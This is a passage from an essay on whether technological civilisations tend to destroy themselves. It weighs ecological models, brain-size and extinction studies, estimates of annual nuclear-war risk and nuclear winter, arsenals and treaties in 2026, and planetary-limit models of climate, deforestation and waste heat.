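*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019) models a predator whose young compete for food with the species that the adults hunt. A body suited to one way of feeding is worse at the other. In the model, evolution keeps improving one stage of life at the expense of the other, until the predators suddenly die out. They cannot return, because the prey now eat too much of the food that the young predators need. If the adults also eat some of their own young, evolution stops before that point and the species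 survives.

*Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction* (Wetherington and Keymer, 2020) comes closer to modelling a shared environment. Its model divides a landscape into a grid of about 65,000 patches, any of which can become uninhabitable. Builders use some of their energy to repair ruined patches, while exploiters put all of theirs into spreading. Builders tend to win if they repair only the patches next to them, because they then get most of the benefit. If their repairs reach further, exploiters move into the restored land first. In some runs the exploiters eliminate the builders, and the habitat collapses because nobody is left to repair it.

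When repairs reach further, the collapse is also more abrupt, and the survivors no longer gather into clusters beforehand. Ecologists have proposed this clustering as an early warning.

The exploiters resemble countries that leave others to prevent a global catastrophe. But both models show only that evolution can lead to extinction under particular assumptions. They cannot show how often this has happened, and the fossil record may not either, because a species that eliminated itself quickly may have left no fossils.

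### Oxygen and the Medea hypothesis

Changing the environment doesn't usually drive a species extinct. Everything an organism does changes its surroundings to some degree, so if such changes usually led to extinction, hardly anything would be alive. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) describes how common they are. Beavers build dams, plants alter the flow of nutrients, and seabird droppings turn scrubby islands into grassland. These changes can also let a species live in places that would otherwise be too harsh.

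A species can transform a planet, harm much of the life on it and still survive for a very long time. Cyanobacteria, microbes that release oxygen as they use sunlight to grow, have changed Earth more than any other organisms. More than two billion years ago they began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. Those that could not tolerate it survived only in places it did not reach, such as mud. Cyanobacteria are still alive today, and the published debate between Mayr and Sagan includes photographs of a living form beside a similar fossil about 950 million years old.

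The palaeontologist Peter Ward argued in his 2009 book *The Medea Hypothesis* that living things tend to make the Earth less habitable. James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis held the opposite, that they help to keep it habitable. Ward named his idea after Medea, who killed her own children in Greek myth. In his view, life caused every mass extinction except the one that followed an asteroid impact 66 million years ago. In one of his mechanisms, warm oceans lose their oxygen, and bacteria that thrive without it release hydrogen sulphide, which poisons animals in the sea and on land.

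Other researchers attribute several of these extinctions mainly to volcanoes. But even if Ward is right about all of them, such events are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. A danger that rare could not explain why a civilisation would end within thousands of years of inventing radio.

The extinction record cannot rule out a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which life usually sterilises its planet, because we could only have evolved on a planet where it didn't. That would help to explain why we see no other civilisations, but the reason would be that few arise, rather than that they destroy themselves.

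### Large brains before and after humans

Brain size offers a more direct test of whether intelligence is dangerous, although the studies seem to contradict one another.

Two studies from 2016 found that living mammals with larger brains tend to be at greater risk of extinction. In work described by Stanford, the biologist Eric Abelson compared several hundred species and found that those with larger brains for their body size were more often endangered. The pattern was strongest among small mammals, and Abelson could not say what caused it.

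*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues, 2016) suggested that larger-brained mammals are more vulnerable because they breed slowly. Among 474 species, those with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Animals that breed slowly take longer to replace their losses. After accounting for slow breeding, the researchers found no separate effect of brain size except among primates, where larger brains were linked to greater vulnerability both directly and through slow breeding.

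Extinct animals show the opposite pattern. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, a period when many large mammals disappeared. At the same body size, the living species had brains 83% larger on average. The gap fell to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between major groups of mammals, and to 14% when they allowed for how closely all the species were related. Much of the raw difference therefore arose because whole groups with small brains, such as the giant relatives of sloths and armadillos, suffered heavy losses. Body size predicted extinction best, but adding brain size improved the prediction.

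Abelson later found a similar advantage over a much longer span, in a study of 224 carnivores that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago (University of Texas at Austin, *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*). Species with larger brains for their size were much less likely to die out in any given period, except among the largest tenth, where brain size made little difference.

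Abelson explains this by arguing that people have changed what kills animals. A clever animal can find new food or build a warmer nest when the climate cools, but its intelligence does not help it survive in a polluted river. The presence of people cannot be the whole explanation, however, because human hunting probably contributed to the extinctions that Dembitzer's team studied, and larger brains still helped animals survive. Animals may learn to avoid hunters more easily than they can adapt to the loss of an entire forest. Many of the most vulnerable animals with small brains may also have died out long ago and so be missing from comparisons of living species.

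Neither pattern is strong evidence about civilisations. The studies of living mammals mostly measure how well animals cope with human technology, and none of those animals has technology of its own to misuse. Slow breeding is a threat to a few thousand gorillas but hardly to eight billion people. The fossil carnivores are better evidence that intelligence helps a species survive natural hazards, but they never faced dangers of their own invention.

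### Our extinct relatives

Extinct members of the human family are the closest comparison, because they made tools and had large brains. Most known species lasted much longer than any civilisation. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the median for species in the wider human family, including the australopiths, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The uncorrected median corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in 900,000 a year, which is somewhat higher than is typical of mammals, but some of these species may have evolved into others instead of dying out.

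The causes of these extinctions are mostly unknown. Our ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, which may be the earliest case of people endangering a human species. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, changes in climate, and inbreeding in small, scattered groups contributed. Some Neanderthal DNA survives in most people alive today.

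There is no evidence that any of these species destroyed itself with its tools. That is slightly reassuring about stone axes and fire, which *Homo erectus* probably used. But none of our relatives could have poisoned an atmosphere or engineered a disease, so we can't use their long survival to judge the danger to a species that can.

Our own record is the only one we have for that hazard, and it began 81 years ago with the first nuclear test. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which suggests that the natural hazard is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. The same method applied to 81 years suggests that the technological hazard is probably below 1 in 35 a year. At that upper limit, half of all civilisations like ours would be gone within about 24 years.

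## How likely nuclear war is to end a civilisation

The hazard rate from nuclear war is the chance per year of a large war multiplied by the chance that such a war ends the civilisation that fights it. These two numbers need different evidence. Historians can study how close the nuclear powers have come to war, but nobody has seen what a large nuclear war does to a planet.

### Alfano's model

Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates the chance of war from close calls:

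hazard = serious incidents per year × chance that an incident escalates to nuclear war

An incident counts if a state put its nuclear forces on heightened alert, a warning system reported an attack that was not happening, or a leader made an explicit nuclear threat during a crisis. Alfano finds seven between 1950 and 1991:

- nuclear threats during the Korean War;
- the Suez crisis of 1956;
- the Cuban missile crisis of 1962;
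- the Yom Kippur War of 1973;
- a false alarm in 1979 at NORAD, the North American air defence command, after someone loaded a training tape;
- the false alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983;
- Able Archer, a NATO exercise that same autumn, which Soviet leaders feared was cover for a real attack.

Seven incidents in 41 years is about one every six years. If each had a 1% chance of escalating to nuclear war, the chance of war was about 0.17% a year, and the median time to a war was about 400 years. Alfano also allows for incidents that stayed secret by dividing the number of known incidents by the share historians have probably found.

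| Scenario | Share of incidents known | Chance that one escalates | Hazard per year | Median time to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 100% | 1% | 0.17% | 406 years |
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 years |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 years |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.55% | 45 years |

Alfano reports a range of roughly 0.1% to 2% a year for states that keep their weapons on high alert, after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. The median in the moderate scenario becomes 161 years, with a 90% range from 11 to 2,181 years.

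The incidents are historical, but Alfano acknowledges that the results are "direct transformations of assumed escalation probabilities" and that eight incidents (the seven above and one in 1995) are too few to correct those assumptions. The absence of a war doesn't establish which rate is right either, because the world had a 53% chance of getting through those 41 years without one at the pessimistic rate and a 95% chance at the optimistic rate.

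The allowance for secret incidents probably makes the hazard look too high. It gives each unknown incident the same chance of escalating as a known one, although the unknown ones also ended without war. A longer list of close calls should therefore lower our estimate of how often they escalate. The radiologist Alan Phillips listed 20 mishaps on the American side and supposed there were about as many on the Soviet side. He guessed that each could have had a 1% or even 10% chance of starting a war. At 10%, the chance of avoiding war in all 40 would have been only 1.5%. It would have been 67% at 1% and 96% at 0.1%. The absence of war is therefore evidence against the 10% guess, but we cannot use it to choose between 1% and 0.1%.

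The danger seems to have been lower since 1991. The only incident on Alfano's list between then and 2020 was in 1995, when Russian forces mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile. With the same 1% chance of escalation, that gives a hazard of about 0.03% a year and a median wait of 2,000 years. But the list ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before India's attacks on Pakistani air and missile bases in May 2025. Those bases probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual assessment by a peace research institute in Stockholm.

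### Other estimates of the chance of war

The cryptographer Martin Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war at around 1% a year. At that rate, there is a 57% chance of a nuclear war before a child born today turns 85. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman borrows a method that engineers use for accidents that have not happened yet. Concorde, for example, had no fatal crashes and looked like the safest airliner in the world until July 2000, when a burst tyre brought one down. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

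Hellman treats nuclear close calls as partial failures of the same kind. The comparison is weaker at the last step, because engineers can learn from other aircraft how often leaking fuel catches fire, but nobody has comparable data on how often a nuclear crisis becomes a nuclear war.

Lundgren (2013), in *WHAT ARE THE ODDS?*, starts with two estimates of the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war. President Kennedy reportedly put it at between one in three and one in two, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1%. Lundgren takes a midpoint of 21%, then lowers it to 7.5% because no war followed, assuming that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as this one. After adding the risk from false alarms and accidents, Lundgren estimates a 44% chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year.

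That result depends heavily on the Petrov alarm. If we exclude it, Lundgren's estimate of the risk from mishaps falls from 35% to 15%, which would bring the total down to about 0.7% a year.

These figures are close to each other and to von Hoerner's 1.5% a year, but they are not independent, because Hellman, Lundgren and Alfano all use Kennedy's odds as evidence and Alfano also draws on Lundgren's work. The Cuban crisis alone adds about 0.6% a year to the average over Hellman's 66-year period if Kennedy's lower figure of one in three was right, but about 0.015% if Bundy was right. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* objects that there is no way to decide between such guesses, even when the people making them have the same information. The record is consistent with a chance of war between 0.1% and 1% a year, but also with a considerably lower one.

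### Luck or working safeguards?

In October 1962, American officials learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against invaders, which became public only in 1992. Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold the story for a week, during which he came to favour a naval blockade.

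American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to reports from 2002, one submarine captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the submarine would have fired.

The crisis gives some support to both views. Kennedy used the extra week to look for a less dangerous option, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, which fits deterrence theory. However, Kennedy could not weigh the risks from the submarine and the battlefield weapons because he did not know about them, and in that respect the world was lucky.

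On 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker when the system reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no hard evidence, but the system was only a few months old, and he thought it made no sense for the United States to attack with just five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight had triggered the satellites' sensors.

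Lundgren describes two ways to read this. Petrov may have done his job, which was to tell real alarms from false ones. Or he may have broken the rules by dismissing an alarm he should have passed on, in which case the system failed and his instinct made up for it. Lundgren adopts the second reading, so the event weighs heavily in his estimate. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to retaliate. Lundgren puts the chance of war after such a report at 40%.

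*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) gives an extreme version of the argument from luck. If a war was stopped by a rare event in someone's brain, practically every civilisation in the same position might destroy itself. But for that to be true, nearly any other officer or leader would have had to choose differently, and Petrov's reasons would have occurred to many people. The long run of close calls without a war also suggests that people usually look for a reason not to fire.

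Alfano warns that the record of close calls may be biased, because people can list only those they survived. This observation selection effect is serious for wars that kill everyone but much weaker for wars that leave hundreds of millions alive, since those survivors would have a nuclear war in their history and we do not. How much we can learn from the absence of a nuclear war therefore depends on how deadly one would be.

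### How a war could cause a famine

Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in and around the target areas. The main threat to everyone else is nuclear winter, which would develop in three steps:

1. **Soot.** Explosions set cities alight. If separate fires merge into a firestorm, the rising heat can carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it does not reach the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years.
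2. **Cooling.** The soot blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall patterns change within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer also lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground.
3. **Crop loss.** Cold, darkness and altered rainfall reduce harvests and livestock, including in countries that took no part in the war. Fisheries suffer too, since in the worst cases the light available to ocean plants falls by up to half.

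This account follows the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. The Academies propose four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals contain.

The study gives no death toll. Its committee reviewed existing research but ran no models, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes, and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is greatest about how modern cities would burn and how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how well firefighters could work after an attack. Soot that stays low would wash out before causing years of cold, so two wars with the same number of explosions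 could affect harvests very differently depending on how high the soot rises.

Published estimates of deaths vary widely. Hellman cites studies in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which together have about 300 weapons, kills up to a billion people by darkening the sky. An opinion article in Common Dreams reports that recent research suggests nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions. These figures come from models that make assumptions about how much soot the fires would produce. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the subject.

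### Survival and recovery

None of these estimates reaches extinction. Extinction would require the cold to kill people even in places with stored food, a mild climate or access to the sea.

Islands far from the fighting are the most promising refuges. The ocean cools more slowly than land, so temperatures on these islands should fall less than in the middle of a continent. Alfano cites research by Kallenborn and Willis on island refuges in a severe nuclear winter. Islands that produce more food than their people eat would do best, although many depend on imported fuel, fertiliser and machine parts.

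Alfano also cites work by Denkenberger and Pearce on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, mushrooms grown on dead trees and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Producing enough for billions of people would take working factories and extensive cooperation, but a few million survivors would need far less. These foods make extinction less likely even if they could not prevent a famine.

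Collapse is a more realistic danger. The Academies warn that failures in trade, finance and communications could harm countries that no bomb had hit. A large war could therefore end advanced industry across the world for a time, although a smaller one might leave whole continents with their factories, universities and governments intact.

Alfano assumes that every nuclear war ends detectable technology for a long period. Alfano accepts that the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on the chance of war, and calculates that if only half of wars had this effect, the median time civilisations stay detectable would double. The table extends the calculation to less deadly wars.

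| Chance of war per year | Median survival time if every war ends the civilisation | If 1 war in 10 does | If 1 war in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 400 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 690 years | 6,900 years |

The chance that a nuclear war ends a civilisation therefore matters as much as the chance of war, and there is even less evidence about it. For example, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. That is consistent with a 0.17% annual chance of nuclear war if about one war in 170 causes such a catastrophe.

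If survivors can rebuild, repeated wars would interrupt a civilisation without ending it. Suppose each war causes a collapse, recovery takes 200 years, and the risk of war then returns to its old level. At a 0.17% annual risk of war, the civilisation would be active about 75% of the time, and at 1%, about a third of the time. Nobody knows how long recovery would take, and it could be much quicker than 200 years if some countries kept their industry, or much slower if survivors lost the skills to run it.

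### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

The world has far fewer nuclear weapons than at the height of the Cold War. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and most of the rest were awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The weapons on alert alone would be enough for the largest war in the Academies' scenarios.

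SIPRI expects the world's total of nuclear warheads to start rising after a long decline, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country. It could have more than 1,000 by 2030, still only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

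Most of the treaties that limited these arsenals are no longer in force. New START, the last one between Russia and the United States, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in May its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

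On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control negotiations and set no timetable. China has resisted three-way limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

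*The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) proposes a modest first step, in which the United States, Russia and China would each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit. All three are already below it, and they could check each other's numbers by satellite, without inspections. But the pledge would not limit warheads, so China could continue to catch up.

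Smaller arsenals would mainly reduce the damage from a war, while the chance of one depends more on how quickly leaders must decide and whether they can talk to one another. Alfano suggests taking missiles off high alert, making warning systems more reliable and improving communication in a crisis. A country could do the first two without a treaty, but better communication requires the other side's cooperation, and SIPRI reports that some nuclear powers now lack direct channels to each other.

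### Would other species fight the same wars?

Alfano's estimates apply to civilisations that resemble Earth during the Cold War, where rival powers threaten each other's existence, keep missiles ready to launch on warning and depend on early-warning systems that are still unreliable. A few people can order a launch, and the two sides communicate poorly. A species with a single government might have no reason to build such an arsenal, and one with several governments might keep its weapons off alert. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* points out that the Cold War standoff may not have been inevitable even on Earth.

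The weapons might differ too. Uranium-235, the type used in bombs, decays by half about every 700 million years, so a species on a much older planet would probably find less of it. Other species might also discover weapons we haven't, which could make accidental war more or less likely.

These differences matter for the number of detectable civilisations, which Alfano calculates would fall by a factor of about 6,200 if L were cut from a million years to 161. As with other causes of self-destruction, a few exceptions would make the reduction much smaller. If one civilisation in a hundred avoided the danger and lasted a million years, and the rest lasted 161, the number would fall by a factor of about 100.

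## Whether a growing civilisation ruins its own planet

A civilisation might ruin its planet just by feeding and powering itself, whereas a nuclear war starts only if somebody launches a weapon. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) argues that this problem must be general, because the laws of thermodynamics are the same everywhere and any society that uses a lot of energy will change its planet. Whether the change is fatal depends on how large and how fast it is, and on whether the inhabitants see it coming and respond.

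### Frank's model of a population and its planet

*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) describes a civilisation and its planet with a few linked equations. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present period, in which people have become a major force shaping the Earth. In the model, a population grows faster by using an energy source. Using that energy also changes the planet, for example by warming it, and the more the planet changes from its original state, the harder it is for the population to survive.

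The simplest version has a single energy source. A second adds a cleaner source that the civilisation can switch to. In the third, the planet can also change so much that it keeps changing by itself.

The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse*, an account from Frank's own university, describes four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Soft landing | The civilisation switches to cleaner energy in time, and population and temperature level off |
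| Die-off | The population overshoots, then falls to a fraction of its peak and steadies |
| Collapse without a switch | The population peaks and drops steeply |
| Collapse despite a switch | The civilisation switches too late, seems stable for a while and then collapses |

Frank compares the die-off to losing seven of every ten people you know and doubts that a complex technological society could survive it. The outcome depends on how quickly the civilisation switches and how sensitive its planet is, according to Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?*. The late collapse surprised Frank most, because for a long time it looks just like a soft landing.

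Reports differ on how common each outcome is in the model. According to an online essay, *How do we know there is such a thing*, Frank told its author that sustainability, die-off and collapse are about equally likely, while Vice reported that die-off was the most common. The shares depend on which inputs the researchers chose to try, so neither report gives an estimate of how many real civilisations survive.

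#### Adding a real climate

In *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021) replaced the abstract planet with a climate model. Their civilisations burn fuel, which raises the birth rate but adds carbon dioxide to the air. Deaths rise with the square of the warming, and at 5°C of warming the extra deaths cancel the population's original growth rate. They fitted the model to Earth's population and temperature since 1820, then moved the planet nearer to the Sun or further away and changed its starting level of carbon dioxide. Each planet could feed at most 20 billion people.

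| Carbon dioxide at the start (parts per million) | Peak population as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% |
| 284, as on Earth in 1820 | 53% |
| 5,500 | 89% |
| 24,000 | Over 98% |

Planets that start with little carbon dioxide are the most fragile, because warming depends on the proportional increase in the gas. An extra 9 parts per million doubles the level on the first planet but barely changes it on the last. Savitch and colleagues doubt that complex animals could evolve above 5,000 parts per million. On most planets below that level, warming stopped population growth well before the planet was full.

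If the civilisation could tolerate less than 5°C of warming, its population typically fell by a fifth within about a century of its peak. With a tolerance of 10°C, the same fall took 384 years on average.

The pessimistic result comes partly from the model's assumptions. Its civilisations never stop burning fuel and nothing removes the carbon dioxide, so the temperature rises for as long as anyone is alive. The model also assumes that burning more fuel raises the birth rate, whereas on Earth birth rates have fallen as countries grew richer. It shows how easily a civilisation can change its climate, but we cannot use it to estimate how many would fail to respond.

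### Bologna and Aquino's deforestation model

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, give humanity less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse. Their model has two equations:

population growth = r × N × (1 − N/(β × R))

change in forest = r′ × R × (1 − R/R₀) − a × N × R

N is the number of people and R is the area of forest. R₀ is the original area of forest, 60 million square kilometres, of which about 40 million remain. People multiply at a rate r of about 1% a year, and forest regrows at a rate r′ of about 0.1%. The constant a sets how fast each person uses up forest, and β is the number of people that each square kilometre of forest can support. As the forest shrinks, so does the maximum population, β × R. The population eventually reaches a peak, which Bologna and Aquino call the "no-return point", and then crashes.

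Meanwhile, technology advances in random spurts. The civilisation survives if its technology reaches a set level before the population peaks.

| People per km² of forest, β | Years from 2000 to the peak | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 22 | Zero |
| 700 | 130 | Under 10% |

Bologna and Aquino consider the first row more realistic, but that version of the model has already failed. Its 170 people on each of 40 million square kilometres come to 6.8 billion, which is less than the 7.5 billion they give as the world's population at the time. The population should also have peaked in about 2022, but it is still growing.

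The "chance of survival" is also misleading, because a civilisation counts as surviving deforestation only if it builds a Dyson sphere. It would have to capture the Sun's whole output, about 20 trillion times the energy people use now. The model does not count planting trees or farming less land as survival. But its assumption about progress is very generous. Energy use grows by about 41% a year during each spurt, compared with an actual average of 2% since 1965. We can therefore learn very little from the odds about whether people can live with fewer forests.

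Bologna and Aquino also assume that people will keep clearing forest at the 2000–2012 rate of about 190,000 square kilometres a year. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* puts the net loss, after regrowth and planting, at 107,000 square kilometres a year in the 1990s and 41,200 in 2015–2025. At the 2015–2025 rate, the remaining forest would last about 1,000 years.

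In *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, Aquino and Bologna (2021) tested another of their own assumptions by letting the population growth rate shrink by about 1.7% a year, as it has since 1960. With a β of 700, the chance of avoiding collapse rose from 10–20% to more than 90%, but with a β below 600 it stayed very low. The result is not a reliable forecast, because it changes this much when one input follows its recent trend.

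### What happened on Easter Island

Both models draw on Easter Island (Rapa Nui), a Pacific island of 164 square kilometres. Bologna and Aquino took their equations from an earlier model of the island's collapse, and they defend the pessimistic value of β partly because the same method seemed to match the island's archaeology.

In the traditional account, the islanders cut down their trees, exhausted their land and destroyed their own society. According to the University of Rochester's article, which repeats this account, settlers arrived between 400 and 700 AD, the population peaked at 10,000 between 1200 and 1500, and only about 2,000 people were left by the 18th century.

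Recent research disputes most of this. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* dates the first settlement to the 12th or 13th century, which leaves much less time for a rise and fall. It tests models of the island's population against both radiocarbon dates and records of environmental change, and finds resilience rather than the collapse described in the traditional account.

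The traditional account also assumes that the islanders fed a large population, growing much of the harvest in extensive rock gardens, which are plots covered with stones. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) mapped these gardens across the island in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* and concluded that the evidence does not support a population boom and crash.

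Ancient DNA provides a separate test, because if most of a population dies, later generations descend from a few survivors and their DNA is less varied. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* analysed 15 islanders who lived between 1670 and 1950 and ruled out a severe population crash in the 1600s, though it could not rule out a small decline. Nobody disputes that the island lost its forest. The best-documented crash came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off many islanders and smallpox killed many of those who remained.

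Easter Island therefore shows that people can strip a small island of trees and go on living there. Without a collapse there, the two models lose their best-known historical example, although their equations might still describe another society.

### The waste-heat limit

Growth in energy use would eventually overheat a planet even if nobody burned fossil fuels. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how long steady growth could last before the planet became too hot. Their formula is

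warming/T = (1 + Q/sunlight absorbed)^¼ − 1

where T is the planet's original temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. The power of a quarter appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C, and each square metre absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight on average. At around 330 kelvins, so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the planet starts to lose its oceans. To reach that temperature, Earth would have to radiate (330/288)⁴ = 1.72 times as much heat as it does now, so waste heat would have to supply another 172 watts per square metre. It now supplies 0.04, which means energy use would have to grow about 4,300-fold. At 2% a year, this takes

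ln(4,300)/ln(1.02) ≈ 420 years.

The table also includes two lower thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss. Rapid warming of 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Warming of 12°C could cause enough heat stress to make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

| Warming from waste heat | Energy use compared with today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
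|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 510 times | 630 | 315 | 210 |
| 12°C | 1,100 times | 700 | 350 | 235 |
| 42°C | 4,300 times | 840 | 420 | 280 |

The choice of threshold makes little difference to the timing. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit at a surface temperature of 100°C, but at 2% growth this adds less than 50 years. Greater efficiency doesn't help much either, since cutting the waste heat per unit of energy by 90% delays reaching any threshold by only 116 years.

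Solar power adds less heat, because most of the light that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Earth reflects about 30% of its sunlight, so perfectly black panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they collect. That delays the thresholds by about 60 years at 2% growth. Wind and hydroelectric power add no direct heat, but they may not be able to supply an exponentially growing economy.

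#### Stopping growth or leaving the planet

Balbi and Lingam see three main paths for a technological species. It can keep growing and die out, usually within 1,000 years. It can stop increasing its energy use, either by choice or after a collapse. Or it can move its industry into space, where the waste heat does not warm the planet. Blanco and colleagues simulated how societies might recover from a collapse.

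If energy use stopped growing at ten times today's level, the waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.12°C, however long that level continued. Slower growth would only delay the warming. At 0.1% a year, the Earth would reach the 42°C threshold in about 8,400 years.

Moving industry into space also works only if energy use on the planet stops growing. If a civilisation moved nine-tenths of its energy use into space but the remaining tenth kept growing at 2% a year, it would gain 116 years, the same as from the improvement in efficiency. It could also shade its planet with mirrors or reflective particles, but it would have to keep adding shade as its energy use grew.

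Even the assumption of exponential growth is doubtful. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) finds that world energy use rose from about 5 trillion watts in 1965 to 20 trillion in 2024, and that a straight line fits the data as well as 2% annual growth does. If energy use keeps rising by about 0.24 trillion watts a year, waste heat would take about 43,000 years to warm the Earth by 6°C, compared with 315 years at 2% growth. Sixty years of data are not enough to determine which projection is closer to the truth.

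Energy use on one planet cannot grow exponentially for thousands of years, and the physics behind this limit is solid. The limit is much weaker as a prediction of extinction, because at 2% growth, warming from waste heat would take about 90 years to rise from one degree to six. People would have to keep increasing their energy use for generations while the planet became noticeably hotter.

### How countries protected the ozone layer

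The ozone layer shows that people can respond to a danger of this kind. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and don't burn. Their stability also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so losing it would have caused more skin cancer and damaged crops and sea life.

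Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs, which they later tightened into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Many Worlds' *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self Destruct?* describes the planetary scientist David Grinspoon's view that this response shows humanity can repair threats it created by accident. The treaty's scientific panel expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

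Countries acted before the damage became a global disaster, but it helped that few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a modest cost. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace because they still supply most of the world's energy. The slow recovery also shows why Frank's late switch is dangerous. CFC-12 stays in the air for more than a century, so if scientists had noticed the problem several decades later, a ban would have come too late to prevent much of the harm.

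### Could climate change cause extinction?

Climate change is already doing serious harm, but current science gives little reason to expect it to kill everyone. None of the scenarios assessed by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, ends in human extinction. Under present policies, the planet will probably warm by somewhat under 3°C by 2100. That would bring deadlier heatwaves, crop failures, rising seas and the loss of many species, and poor countries would suffer most.

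Warming comes mostly from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam estimate that these gases currently add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat. Ord cites a range of 2.5–4°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which we can use to estimate roughly how much carbon dioxide it would take to reach the warming thresholds above.

| Warming | Carbon dioxide needed (parts per million) |
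|---|---|
| 6°C | 800–1,500 |
| 12°C | 2,300–7,900 |

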